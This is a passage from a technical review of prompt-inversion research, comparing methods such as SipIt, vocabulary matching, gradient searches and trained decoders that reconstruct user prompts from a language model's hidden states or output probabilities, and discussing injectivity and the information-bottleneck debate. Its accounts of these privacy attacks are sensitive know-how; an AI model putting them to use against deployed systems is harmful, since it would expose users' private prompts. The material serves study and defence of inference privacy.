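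SipIt tried about 270 tokens per position in Llama-3.1-8B and took 55 seconds per token, compared with about 2.4 seconds here. The comparison is loose because SipIt ran on a 4-bit version of the model and the implementations differ. The texts also suited the ranking because they were ordinary educational web pages. For a random password, a language model's ranking would be little better than an arbitrary order, while SipIt's gradient doesn't depend on how plausible the text is.

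### How close is close enough?

Like SipIt's tolerance, the threshold ε allows for small numerical differences between two runs of the model. Pal, Choi and colleagues point out in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a blog post about the same attack, that a loose threshold could leave many possible texts. If two tokens passed at each of 50 positions, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

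Thomas and colleagues chose the threshold ε separately for each layer, using 50 other texts. For Llama, it rose from 0.6 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 26. This model's states have 4,096 entries, so an L1 distance of 156 means a Euclidean distance of at least 156/√4,096 ≈ 2.4. The closest pair of prompts in Nikolaou and colleagues' search had final-layer states only 0.620 apart. Such a loose threshold can work because the algorithm compares only candidates that share a prefix and end in different tokens, which are much easier to distinguish than two nearly identical prompts.

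The few failures usually involved newlines, hyphens or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". Suppose ε is 150, the right token is a newline at distance 90, and a full stop is at distance 140. If the language model ranks the full stop higher, the algorithm accepts it without testing the newline. A token that is unexpected in its context has many others ranked above it, so the algorithm is more likely to accept a wrong one first. The order of the candidates therefore affects accuracy as well as speed.

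Thomas and colleagues say that searching the full vocabulary would completely avoid these errors, but it would fix only the cases where the right token is the nearest, which they say is usually but not always true.

SipIt also accepts the first candidate within a tolerance, though it uses Euclidean distance and, as printed, has no fallback if nothing matches. Nikolaou and colleagues claim that the earlier method "must score all vocabulary tokens before committing" because it lacks a proof of injectivity. This is wrong if scoring means running the attacked model on each token, because the earlier method stops at the first match and reaches the end of the vocabulary only if nothing passes. Its language model does assign a probability to every token, but that takes a single run, and SipIt also ranks every embedding by its distance from the current vector.

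Thomas and colleagues don't prove that vocabulary matching recovers prompts exactly. They assume that different candidates rarely have matching states, and treat their results as evidence for this. But SipIt's correctness theorem holds for any order of candidates, including a language model's ranking. The same argument shows that vocabulary matching recovers the prompt with probability one if the observed states are exact and ε is smaller than every gap between candidates.

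### Optimizing first and choosing a token once

Słowikowski and Majewski also recover one position at a time, but they test real tokens only after a gradient search has finished. At each position, they start from a vector and adjust it for up to K steps so that the state it produces approaches the observed one. They then take the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the final vector and run the model on each in turn. They choose the first token that reproduces the observed state, or the nearest token if none does.

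They tested the method on GPT-2 Small with 10-token prompts from the web-page collection C4:

| Setting | Steps K | Candidates C | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The fast setting recovered only 10% of prompts taken from Wikipedia.

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider candidate window, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and the old window of 2,000 candidates, they recovered about 84%. The extra steps would then account for about 17 percentage points of the improvement and the wider window for about 14, though the samples of prompts were different. Exact recovery also rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000 with the window unchanged, which contradicts their argument that more steps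 can't help with the tokens the method gets wrong.

Even the widest window covers only a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so it can leave out the correct token. With a window covering the whole vocabulary, the method would test every token if necessary, as SipIt does. Most of the method's errors therefore come from stopping the search too early.

On the same 100 prompts and the same graphics card, SipIt was both faster and more accurate:

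| Method | Seconds per token | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 0.65 | 100% |
| Baseline | 17.8 | 73% |
| High accuracy | 30.6 | 96% |

SipIt tests a real token after every gradient step, so it can stop as soon as one matches. The other method keeps adjusting its vector until the error falls below a set level or it reaches its step limit, even if the right token is already the nearest to that vector.

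### Which tokens go wrong?

In the baseline setting, Słowikowski and Majewski counted 542 wrong tokens across 450 prompts. The correct token was most often a common word or punctuation mark, such as "the", "and", "of" or a comma, and in 417 cases it began with a space. They attribute this to common words being close together in GPT-2's embedding table. If several embeddings are almost the same distance from the final vector, a small error can put the wrong one first. They conclude that names, technical terms and random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose.

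The counts are weak evidence for this, because common words would account for most of the errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. GPT-2 splits "The cat sat on the mat." into seven tokens, and five of them (71%) begin with a space, not far below the 77% among the errors. Earlier errors may also have caused many of the later ones. About 149 of the 450 prompts contained an error, so at least 393 of the 542 wrong tokens came after another wrong token in the same prompt. A better test would compare error rates for different kinds of token, counting only the first error in each prompt.

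The explanation may still be right, since SipIt also searches near an embedding and was also faster on random tokens. Vocabulary matching has the opposite weakness, because a language model ranks words like "the" and "of" near the top of the list but an unexpected token far down. A search that alternated between the two rankings would need at most about twice as many tries as the better one, although nobody seems to have tested this.

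### Detecting a wrong token

Reading a recovered text is not a reliable way to find errors, because words like "the" and "a" can both look plausible. Słowikowski and Majewski instead use what they call the discrete loss, which is the mean squared difference between the observed state and the state that the model computes for the chosen token. They add up this loss from the start of the prompt to each position.

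In a test on 2,000 prompts, this running total stayed around 10⁻¹¹ when every token was right. When a token was wrong, the total jumped at that position and kept growing, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten billion times larger than in correct recoveries. Someone without the original text can therefore tell whether the recovery worked and where it first went wrong.

Any method that runs the model on its chosen token can record this signal, although Słowikowski and Majewski present it as an advantage of choosing a token only once and say that SipIt gives it up. SipIt and vocabulary matching both calculate the same kind of distance before accepting a token. SipIt uses it to reject wrong tokens instead of reporting them afterwards.

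The clear separation also depends on nearly exact states. The wrong tokens that Thomas and colleagues accepted had all passed their threshold, so it could not have flagged them.

### Recovering all positions at once

The white-box attacks in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adjust a vector for every position at once, rather than working from left to right, until the resulting states approach the observed ones. They then replace each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction, but they don't run the model on the chosen tokens to check them.

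Their simpler attack, Embedding Recovery, adjusts the vectors directly. It works in early layers, but by layer 8 the gradients can reach about 10¹² and the search becomes unstable. For deeper layers they use Token Basis Selection, which writes each vector as a weighted sum of fixed perpendicular vectors, adjusts the weights and limits the size of the result. This doesn't reduce the number of variables, but it keeps the gradients manageable.

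Both attacks were tested on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The F1 score measures token overlap, and a perfect score is 100.

| Attack | Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
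| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Embedding Recovery's exact-match rate fell from 53% at layer 2 to 6% at layer 8, while its F1 score barely changed. A single wrong token prevents an exact match, and at layer 8 the attack often inserted a few stray tokens.

The failures in deep layers are more likely to come from the optimization and the missing check than from the states themselves. Dong and colleagues suggest that deep states are harder to invert because they contain less information about the text, but the F1 score was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which doesn't fit a steady loss of information. Thomas and colleagues also recovered 99.7% of their texts exactly from layer 26 of another 32-layer Llama model.

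On longer prompts, the attack recovered most of the tokens but rarely the whole text. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets and used states from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, the attack had F1 scores of 97.9 and 96.7 on the two medical datasets and 92.1 and 94.5 on the two coding datasets, but it recovered no prompt exactly. They describe a 4,112-token medical prompt as nearly perfectly recovered, though its F1 score of 86.9 means that roughly one token in eight is wrong or missing.

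Many of the wrong tokens had similar meanings to the right ones. In one case the attack chose "boyfriend" instead of "friend", whose embedding was the third nearest. Running the model on the three nearest tokens would probably have corrected this.

The attack had a higher F1 score on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (88.3) than on the 8-billion-parameter one (78.5) when run with the same settings on one of the medical datasets, but it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

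The attack did much better on Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialized in programming, where it exactly recovered 64% and 50% of the long prompts from the two coding datasets. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5, it exactly recovered 13% of the long prompts from the first dataset. Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen is easier to invert than Llama because its attention includes bias terms. They didn't test this, and bias terms can't explain the difference between the two Qwen models, since both have them.

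### How one wrong token affects the rest

A left-to-right search builds on the tokens it has already chosen, so even a small error rate matters in long prompts. If the risk per token stayed the same, a method that recovers 97.5% of 10-token prompts would recover 88% of 50-token prompts and only 8% of 1,000-token prompts. Thomas and colleagues reached 99.7% on 50-token texts in Llama's layer 26, which on the same assumption would fall to 94% at 1,000 tokens.

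However, a wrong token doesn't always make the later ones wrong. In Słowikowski and Majewski's baseline test, prompts with an error averaged about 3.6 wrong tokens out of 10. If first errors were equally likely at every position and made every later token wrong, the average would be 5.5. A state depends strongly on its own token, so the right candidate can still be the nearest when the prefix contains a mistake.

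The effect of an error depends on the matching rule. With a tight tolerance, SipIt would find no match after an error. Vocabulary matching would choose the nearest token, which might be correct, but only after testing all 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary instead of about 100. A sudden lack of matches is also a sign that an earlier token is wrong, so the search could go back and try another candidate there, but none of these algorithms does this.

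Dong and colleagues' attacks avoid the problem because they don't finalize any token until the end. In one of their examples, a 384-token prompt, the mistakes are scattered and the words after them are mostly right. Someone could use such a result as a first draft and check it from left to right, trying the few nearest tokens first at each position. This might combine the draft's speed with SipIt's accuracy, but it would still need the state at every position.

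## Can the prompt be recovered from the last token's state alone?

In principle, the prompt can be recovered from the last token's state alone, because almost surely no other prompt produces the same state. But Nikolaou and colleagues left finding an efficient algorithm to future work, and no known method recovers prompts reliably from that state. Most researchers who start from a single vector train a second model to guess the text. These models usually get the topic and some of the words right.

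### A unique answer can be hard to find

SipIt checks one token at a time against the state at its position. With only the last state, a search has to run the model on whole candidate prompts, and there are about 10⁹⁴ candidates for a prompt of 20 GPT-2 tokens. The number of per-position states also shows the prompt's length, but a search from one vector may have to try every length.

Restricting the search to plausible text reduces the number of candidates, but still leaves too many to try. At about 3 bits per token, there are about 10¹⁸ plausible 20-token prompts. Testing them all at 100,000 per second would take about 300,000 years.

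Factoring is similar. The number 8,051 is the product of exactly one pair of primes, 83 and 97. Checking that pair takes one multiplication, but finding it takes a search, and no publicly known method is fast enough on ordinary computers to factor numbers like this with many hundreds of digits. Cryptographers use the term "one-way function" for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

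Nobody has proved that the map from prompts to last-token states is one-way. A good cryptographic hash gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs, whereas similar prompts often have similar last-token states. The distance between a candidate prompt's state and the observed state therefore gives a search some guidance. But a prompt with its first ten tokens right and its last ten wrong may still have a state far from the observed one, so the distance doesn't show which tokens to keep.

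### Half the words from one vector

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the last-token state. A small network, called an adapter, converts the state into several vectors, which a second language model takes as input as if they were token embeddings and uses to reconstruct the text. They trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and their states, usually leaving the second model unchanged, and tested it on 1,000 other passages.

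ROUGE-1 measures word recovery by comparing the words in two texts, ignoring their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" score 1 on ROUGE-1 but 0 on ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of neighbouring words. For 16-token passages, the best layer of each model gave ROUGE-1 scores from 0.46 (Llama-3.2-3B) to 0.64 (Gemma-7B), and ROUGE-2 scores from 0.25 to 0.42. So the decoder recovers about half of the words, but often not in the right order.

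Longer passages were harder to recover. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at both 128 and 256. Much of the overlap could be words such as "the" and "of", which most English passages share. The meaning was better preserved. When another language model rated how well the topic matched, the score was still at least 0.68 out of 1 at 256 tokens.

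The mistakes are often in names and numbers. One passage introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, and the decoder's version had 14 films submitted to the 80th. A language model can produce a sentence like that partly from having learned how Wikipedia lists begin. But the decoder also relies on the state, because an adapter that Zhao and colleagues trained on states paired with unrelated texts did much worse.

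Vec2Text, an older method for recovering text from embeddings (vectors that a specialized model produces to represent a whole text), writes a draft and then repeatedly corrects it. On last-token states, its draft scored about as well as Rep2Text on Wikipedia text, but 50 rounds of correction didn't improve the score. Vec2Text does better on the embeddings it was designed for. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, a 2026 test of commercial embedding models, reports exact matches, after normalizing the text, for up to 47.4% of health-related instructions.

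### Missing information or a weak decoder?

The fall in scores with length, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an information bottleneck, could also come from the decoder. A low ROUGE score doesn't show whether the state lacks the information or the decoder can't read it, and a weak decoder would do worse on longer texts even if the state determined every word.

In the Academy Awards example, we could run the original model on both versions of the sentence and compare the resulting states with the observed one. The theorem implies that the two states almost surely differ, so only the correct version would match. The state therefore distinguishes the 37th ceremony from the 80th, even though the decoder got it wrong. A successful reconstruction shows that the state contains the information, but a failed one shows only that this decoder, with this training, didn't recover it.

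Several Rep2Text results suggest that the decoder limits how much text is recovered. The same Mistral-7B states gave ROUGE-1 scores between 0.47 and 0.52 with different decoders, and the largest decoder, with 72 billion parameters, did slightly worse than one with 3 billion. Every measure also improved as the training set grew from 10,000 to 640,000 passages. The states were the same throughout, so information missing from them can't explain these differences.

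A single vector is also large enough to hold a long prompt. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed an adjustable vector in front of a text and optimized the vector until the unchanged model could reproduce the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% per-token accuracy. It also worked for 792 tokens of random words, which the model couldn't have guessed.

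The experiment shows that Llama-3.1-8B, which Rep2Text also uses as a decoder, can write out a long text from one suitable vector. These input vectors were specially optimized, however, so it doesn't show how much text can be read from a natural last-token state. A suitable vector very probably exists for a 16-token passage, but Rep2Text lacks an adapter that can find it from the last-token state.

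### Better decoders

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) recovers more from last-token states by changing how the decoder is trained. Its method, AVPO, starts with ordinary training on texts of up to 64 tokens. The decoder then writes eight reconstructions of each text, another model scores them, and further training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores depend on whether a reader could answer questions about the original from the reconstruction, and on whether names and numbers match.

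| Decoder for Llama-3.1-8B states | Question score before | After four rounds | Repetitive outputs before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.458 | 0.608 | 0.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.624 | 1.5% | 36.6% |

The rise in the question score suggests that the first decoder had missed information that was in the state. However, the outputs also became nearly twice as long, and about a third of them were highly repetitive. The same model provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so part of the gain may come from the decoder learning to write text that this model scores highly. According to the paper, a failed reconstruction may reflect the decoder's limits.

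In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to produce any text whose hidden state points in a similar direction to the given one, rather than recover the original prompt. On Qwen3.6-27B, the cosine similarity between the two states, after subtracting a mean state from both, averaged 0.80 for a single attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64, where 1 is a perfect match. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of ordinary text averaged 0.60.

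A high similarity doesn't mean the decoder has recovered the prompt. One source sentence described a woman whose letters stopped after a telegram and who kept a ration book in a drawer. The decoder wrote about a woman who didn't speak of the war and put letters in a drawer. The source never mentions a war, so the decoder had recovered something the sentence implies but not its wording. Anyone with the original model can still measure how close the decoded text's state is to the source's, so the text would be a reasonable starting point for an exact search.

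*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes another decoder that works from a single state, trained on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and states from Llama 3.2 1B. It also recovers the meaning of a prompt but not its exact words.

### From hidden states to next-token probabilities

The model turns its final last-token state r into probabilities for the next token in three steps:

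p = softmax(U · LN(r))

Here LN is the final layer normalization and U is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that the map from prompts to these probabilities is almost surely injective too. When it is injective, two different prompts never give exactly the same probabilities for every possible next token.

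All three steps are real-analytic, so we again need to find only one parameter setting that separates a given pair of prompts. Their states must still differ after the normalization and after multiplication by the output matrix U. If all the rows of U were identical, every token would get the same score and every prompt would give the same probabilities.

Hu and colleagues choose embeddings that keep the two prompts' normalized states different. They then set the first row of U to the first prompt's normalized state, the second row to the second prompt's, and all other rows to zero. Suppose the normalized states are (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and (1.22, 0, −1.22), and the vocabulary has three tokens. The first prompt gives the scores 3, −3 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 95%, 0.2% and 4.7%. The second prompt gives the same probabilities with the first two swapped.

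This construction needs an output matrix that can be set freely. GPT-2's weight tying prevents this, but adjusting the gain γ of the final normalization instead repairs the proof. The rest of the argument about training still applies, with the same assumptions and exceptions. For example, the repeated-token prompts that collide in a rotary model without a start token also give identical probabilities.

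Computing the state from the probabilities requires more of U. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the fact that for any two tokens i and j

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · h

where uᵢ and uⱼ are their rows in U and h is the normalized state. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation. If h has d entries and the vocabulary provides d independent equations, anyone who knows U can solve for h. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries per state and 32,000 tokens, so 4,097 well-chosen probabilities are enough. Without U, the same probabilities still give h up to an unknown linear transformation, and a trained decoder can work with that.

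So the full list of probabilities is almost as good as the last-token state, and inverting it is about as hard. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) introduced the task and reported exact recovery of 26.6% of prompts from a single list of probabilities in Llama-2 7B. Nazir and colleagues got similar results from one list, and better ones when they also used the probabilities at later steps of the model's answer. For Llama 2 Chat, they recovered these shares of prompts exactly:

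| Prompts | One step | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training prompts | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Coding requests | 3.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversations from Anthropic's Helpful/Harmless data | 1.5% | 13.0% |

The first column shows how much a decoder depends on having seen similar prompts. The second column describes recovery from several vectors rather than one, because each step supplies a new vector. Models often repeat or paraphrase the prompt in their answers, so a word that is hard to read from the first vector may be easy to read from a later one.

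The closest approach to exact recovery from one vector is SODA, a search algorithm that needs the model's weights. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used it to recover natural texts of up to 17 tokens from a model's logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. SODA found four times as many exact matches as the best earlier method. Anyone with the weights and the final last-token state can compute the next-token logits, so a similar search could also start from that state.

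SODA also never returned a wrong prompt as a match. Injectivity helps to explain this, because if no other prompt gives the same logits, an exact match must be the right prompt. But injectivity doesn't help the search find that match. Skapars and colleagues tested models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters and found that input length and vocabulary size affected the difficulty more than model size did.

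### Why sampled text is different

Different prompts can produce the same answer, and one prompt can produce many answers because the model usually samples each token. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for any prompt that would lead to a similar answer. They train a model to predict text backwards, which they can sample from to get several plausible prompts for one answer.

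Many samples reveal more than one sample does, because the frequency of each token approaches its probability. But if a token has a probability of 50% after one prompt and 50.1% after another, it takes about a million samples to tell the prompts apart with reasonable confidence. Injectivity guarantees only that some difference exists, and it could be much smaller than 0.1 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 of its answers. In theory, the true instruction is the only one that fits best on average over all possible answers. But their dataset was a finite sample, and it also excluded unlikely tokens and badly formatted answers.

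In 18 of 20 runs, the search method SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal but was worded differently from the true one. The true prompts fit the data better on average, with a loss (a measure of how badly a prompt fits) of 0.410, compared with 0.437 for SALVE's prompts.

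## Does injectivity refute the claim that models discard information?

Injectivity refutes this claim if it means that a hidden state no longer determines the prompt. But researchers who write that a model discards, forgets or compresses its input often mean that a simple probe can no longer read a token, that later layers don't use it, or that a little noise would hide it. All of these can be true of an injective model.

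Nikolaou and colleagues conclude more broadly that all information about the prompt is almost surely preserved from end to end, and that this challenges accounts in which networks learn by compressing their input. Whether they are right depends on how "information" is defined.

### Total information

The entropy of a prompt X measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about it before we see any hidden state:

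H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of prompt x. Suppose the prompt is "yes yes", "yes no", "no yes" or "no no", each with probability 1/4. Then H(X) is 2 bits, one for each word. The mutual information between the prompt and a state T is the part of this uncertainty that disappears once we know the state:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

If the four prompts have four different states, the state leaves no uncertainty about the prompt, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If "yes no" and "no yes" had the same state, the state would leave two equally likely prompts half of the time. H(X | T) would then be 0.5 bits and the mutual information 1.5 bits.

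In an injective model, the mutual information therefore equals H(X) at every layer, and training cannot change it. The only exception is the last-token state before the first layer, which encodes only the last token and so carries 1 bit in this example.

If we pick one of the 100,000 prompts in Nikolaou and colleagues' search at random, its state carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits of information about the prompt at each layer of each model. A model with random weights would almost surely give the same 16.6 bits, so we learn little about a model by measuring this quantity.

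Mutual information also ignores how far apart the states are. Suppose each state is a single number. Layer A gives the four prompts the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, while layer B gives them 0, 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003. Adding Gaussian noise to the states changes the mutual information as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.0000001 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
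| 0.1 | 2 bits | 0.00000001 bits |

With the larger noise, layer B's states are practically indistinguishable. But if the next layer multiplied them by 100,000 before the noise was added, they would become layer A's states and remain distinguishable. So a measurement of information under noise depends on the size of the noise and where it is added, as well as on the states.

### The information bottleneck dispute

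Researchers had already argued about whether smaller networks discard information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained a network to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes and found that the mutual information between the input and each layer rose early in training and then slowly fell. They proposed that the network learns to generalize by discarding irrelevant details during the second phase, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes this loss of information.

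The trained network had no randomness, so each input pattern always produced the same numbers. To measure the mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell in. The units used tanh, which flattens out as its output approaches −1 or 1. If a unit has a weight of 1, the inputs 1 and 2 give outputs of 0.76 and 0.96, which fall in different bins. If training raises the weight to 3, the outputs become 0.995 and 0.99999, which both fall in the top bin. The measured information drops even though the outputs still differ.

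In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the drop with tanh but found none with ReLU. The drop also disappeared from the tanh network when they spaced the bins evenly over each unit's input instead of its output. Networks without compression could still generalize. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, produced about as much compression as training on random batches.

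*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained the problem with an argument close to the later theorem about transformers. If a network uses a strictly increasing function such as tanh and has finitely many possible inputs, the map from inputs to a layer's outputs is injective for all weights except a set of measure zero. The mutual information in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network was therefore always 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely patterns. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves approached this constant.

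The real change was in the distance between states. Goldfeld and colleagues studied this by adding noise to the units as part of the network, so that the mutual information could actually fall. In their smallest example, a single tanh unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate 3 from the rest. As its weight grows from zero, the four outputs spread apart and the mutual information rises. Then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 crowd together near −1, and the information dips each time the noise blurs another of them into the group. If the three became completely indistinguishable, the information would fall from 2 bits to 0.81.

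A larger tanh network with noise behaved the same way. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained its weights to discourage such clustering, the compression almost vanished, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. So this network didn't need compression to generalize. In an image classifier, even two bins per unit were enough to distinguish nearly all of 10,000 images at every layer, which shows how hard it is to merge states that have many entries.

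Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), credits this work with clarifying the geometry behind compression. The evidence on when compression occurs is still mixed. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the results as inconsistent, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study that found compression even with ReLU activations, on a task where part of the input was irrelevant.

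Goldfeld and colleagues had already objected to the claim that models discard information in the case of simpler networks, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem extends the objection to transformers. The theorem rules out a literal fall in mutual information, but states can still cluster or occupy fewer dimensions. In Nikolaou and colleagues' smaller test of one-token continuations in GPT-2 Small, the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the states vary in, fell from 20.8 after the first layer to 16.4 after the last. The states became more compressed in this sense, but none merged, and the smallest distances between them grew.

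### Usable information

An encrypted message can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans and still be useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is reading. For a chosen set V of predictors, the usable information in a state T about a property Y is

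I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | T)

Here H_V(Y | T) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve when it has access to the state, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without that access. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct answer. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

With a smaller V, usable information can rise or fall while the total stays fixed. Take the four prompts again, and write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose that the first layer stores the two words in order, and the second stores the second word followed by a 1 if the words differ and a 0 if they match:

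| Prompt | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| no no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| no yes | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| yes no | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| yes yes | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both layers give the four prompts different states, so each carries 2 bits. Let V contain only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the state's entries and turn it into a probability. In the first layer, a linear probe can predict the first word perfectly. But it can't predict whether the words differ, because no weighted sum is high for both (0, 1) and (1, 0) and low for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best it can do is output 50% for every prompt.

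In the second layer, the information a linear probe can use about the first word has fallen from 1 bit to 0, and the information it can use about whether the words differ has risen from 0 bits to 1. Someone using linear probes might conclude that the model had forgotten the first word, but a small neural network could read both properties from either layer.

Conversely, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text increases its usable information. Mutual information can't increase this way, because processing a message can't add information that wasn't already in it.

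### Four meanings of "discard"

Claims that a model discards a token can therefore mean at least four things, each of which calls for different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Does injectivity refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The state no longer determines the token | Prompts with different tokens have exactly the same state | Yes, where the theorem applies |
| A linear probe can't read the token | Trained probes have low accuracy | No |
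| Later layers don't use the token | Changing how the state encodes the token doesn't affect the predictions | No |
| Noise hides the token | The states are closer together than the noise is large | No |

Injectivity refutes the claim only within limits, because rounding makes some different prompts share the same last-token state once prompts are long enough. The theorem is also compatible with representational collapse, in which states get ever closer without becoming identical.

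Whether a model uses a difference is a separate matter from whether the difference exists. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes use with the Fisher information matrix

F = E[g gᵀ]

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the next token with respect to the hidden state, and the average runs over the model's own predictions. A small change δ to the state changes the predicted probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Fδ is zero, the change has no effect at this level of approximation.

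Adding the same constant to every entry of GPT-2's final-layer state doesn't change its predictions, because the last layer normalization removes the constant. Two different prompts will almost never produce states that differ only by such a constant, since the next-token probabilities are almost surely injective too. But most of the distance between two states could lie in directions that barely affect the predictions.

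### Token erasure

A well-documented case of apparent forgetting involves words split into several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which have little to do with the word's meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to such tokens inside the model.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens from The Pile. Separate probes used the state at one position to predict the token there, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one. They tested the probes on names in factual statements that the model completed correctly, with 5,063 examples for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. They also tested them on the last tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia, about 81,000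 for Llama-2-7b and 92,000 for Llama-3-8b.

At the last token of a multi-token name or word, the probes' accuracy on that token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers. Other kinds of token didn't show this drop. For single-token names, for instance, the probes still identified the preceding token nearly 100% of the time. Feucht and colleagues called the effect erasure and suggested that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

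They also tried to use erasure to find the words that a model treats as units. Their score is the drop in the probability of the correct tokens between layers 1 and 9, minus any drop for tokens outside the candidate word. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 repeated sequences for Llama-2-7b, 45% of which were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b, it picked out about 900, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. Even in Llama-2-7b, it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. So although erasure is clear on average, it doesn't reliably identify individual words.

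These measurements concern what a linear probe can read, so injectivity doesn't contradict them. It is incompatible with a literal reading of "erasure", in which the state at "astern" no longer determines the tokens of "northeastern". Thomas and colleagues recovered web texts exactly from states as deep as layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Such texts contain many multi-token words, so the result supports the claim that the state still determines the current token. However, the search already had the earlier tokens when it tested each new one, whereas a probe has only a single state.

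One possible explanation is that the model changes how it encodes the tokens. Suppose that by layer 9 the state contains one vector that stands for "northeastern". That vector implies that the last token is "astern", but a linear probe would have to learn this separately for each word. The probes had little chance to do so, because the median name in the test never occurred in their training data. Feucht and colleagues report this to show that names were no rarer in the training data than the other sequences. But tokens outside names may keep the same code in every word, which a probe can learn from other examples. Training the probes on many occurrences of the same names would help test this explanation.

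The experiment also didn't test whether later layers use the individual tokens. If they use the spelling of "northeastern", they may not have to get it from the last token's state, because attention can also reach the earlier positions, where accuracy dropped less.

### Do language models store little about their input?

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, makes a stronger claim about whole prompts: that the vectors language models produce usually contain "relatively little input information". He trained decoders to reconstruct texts from the final last-token state and counted the tokens they got right:

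| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

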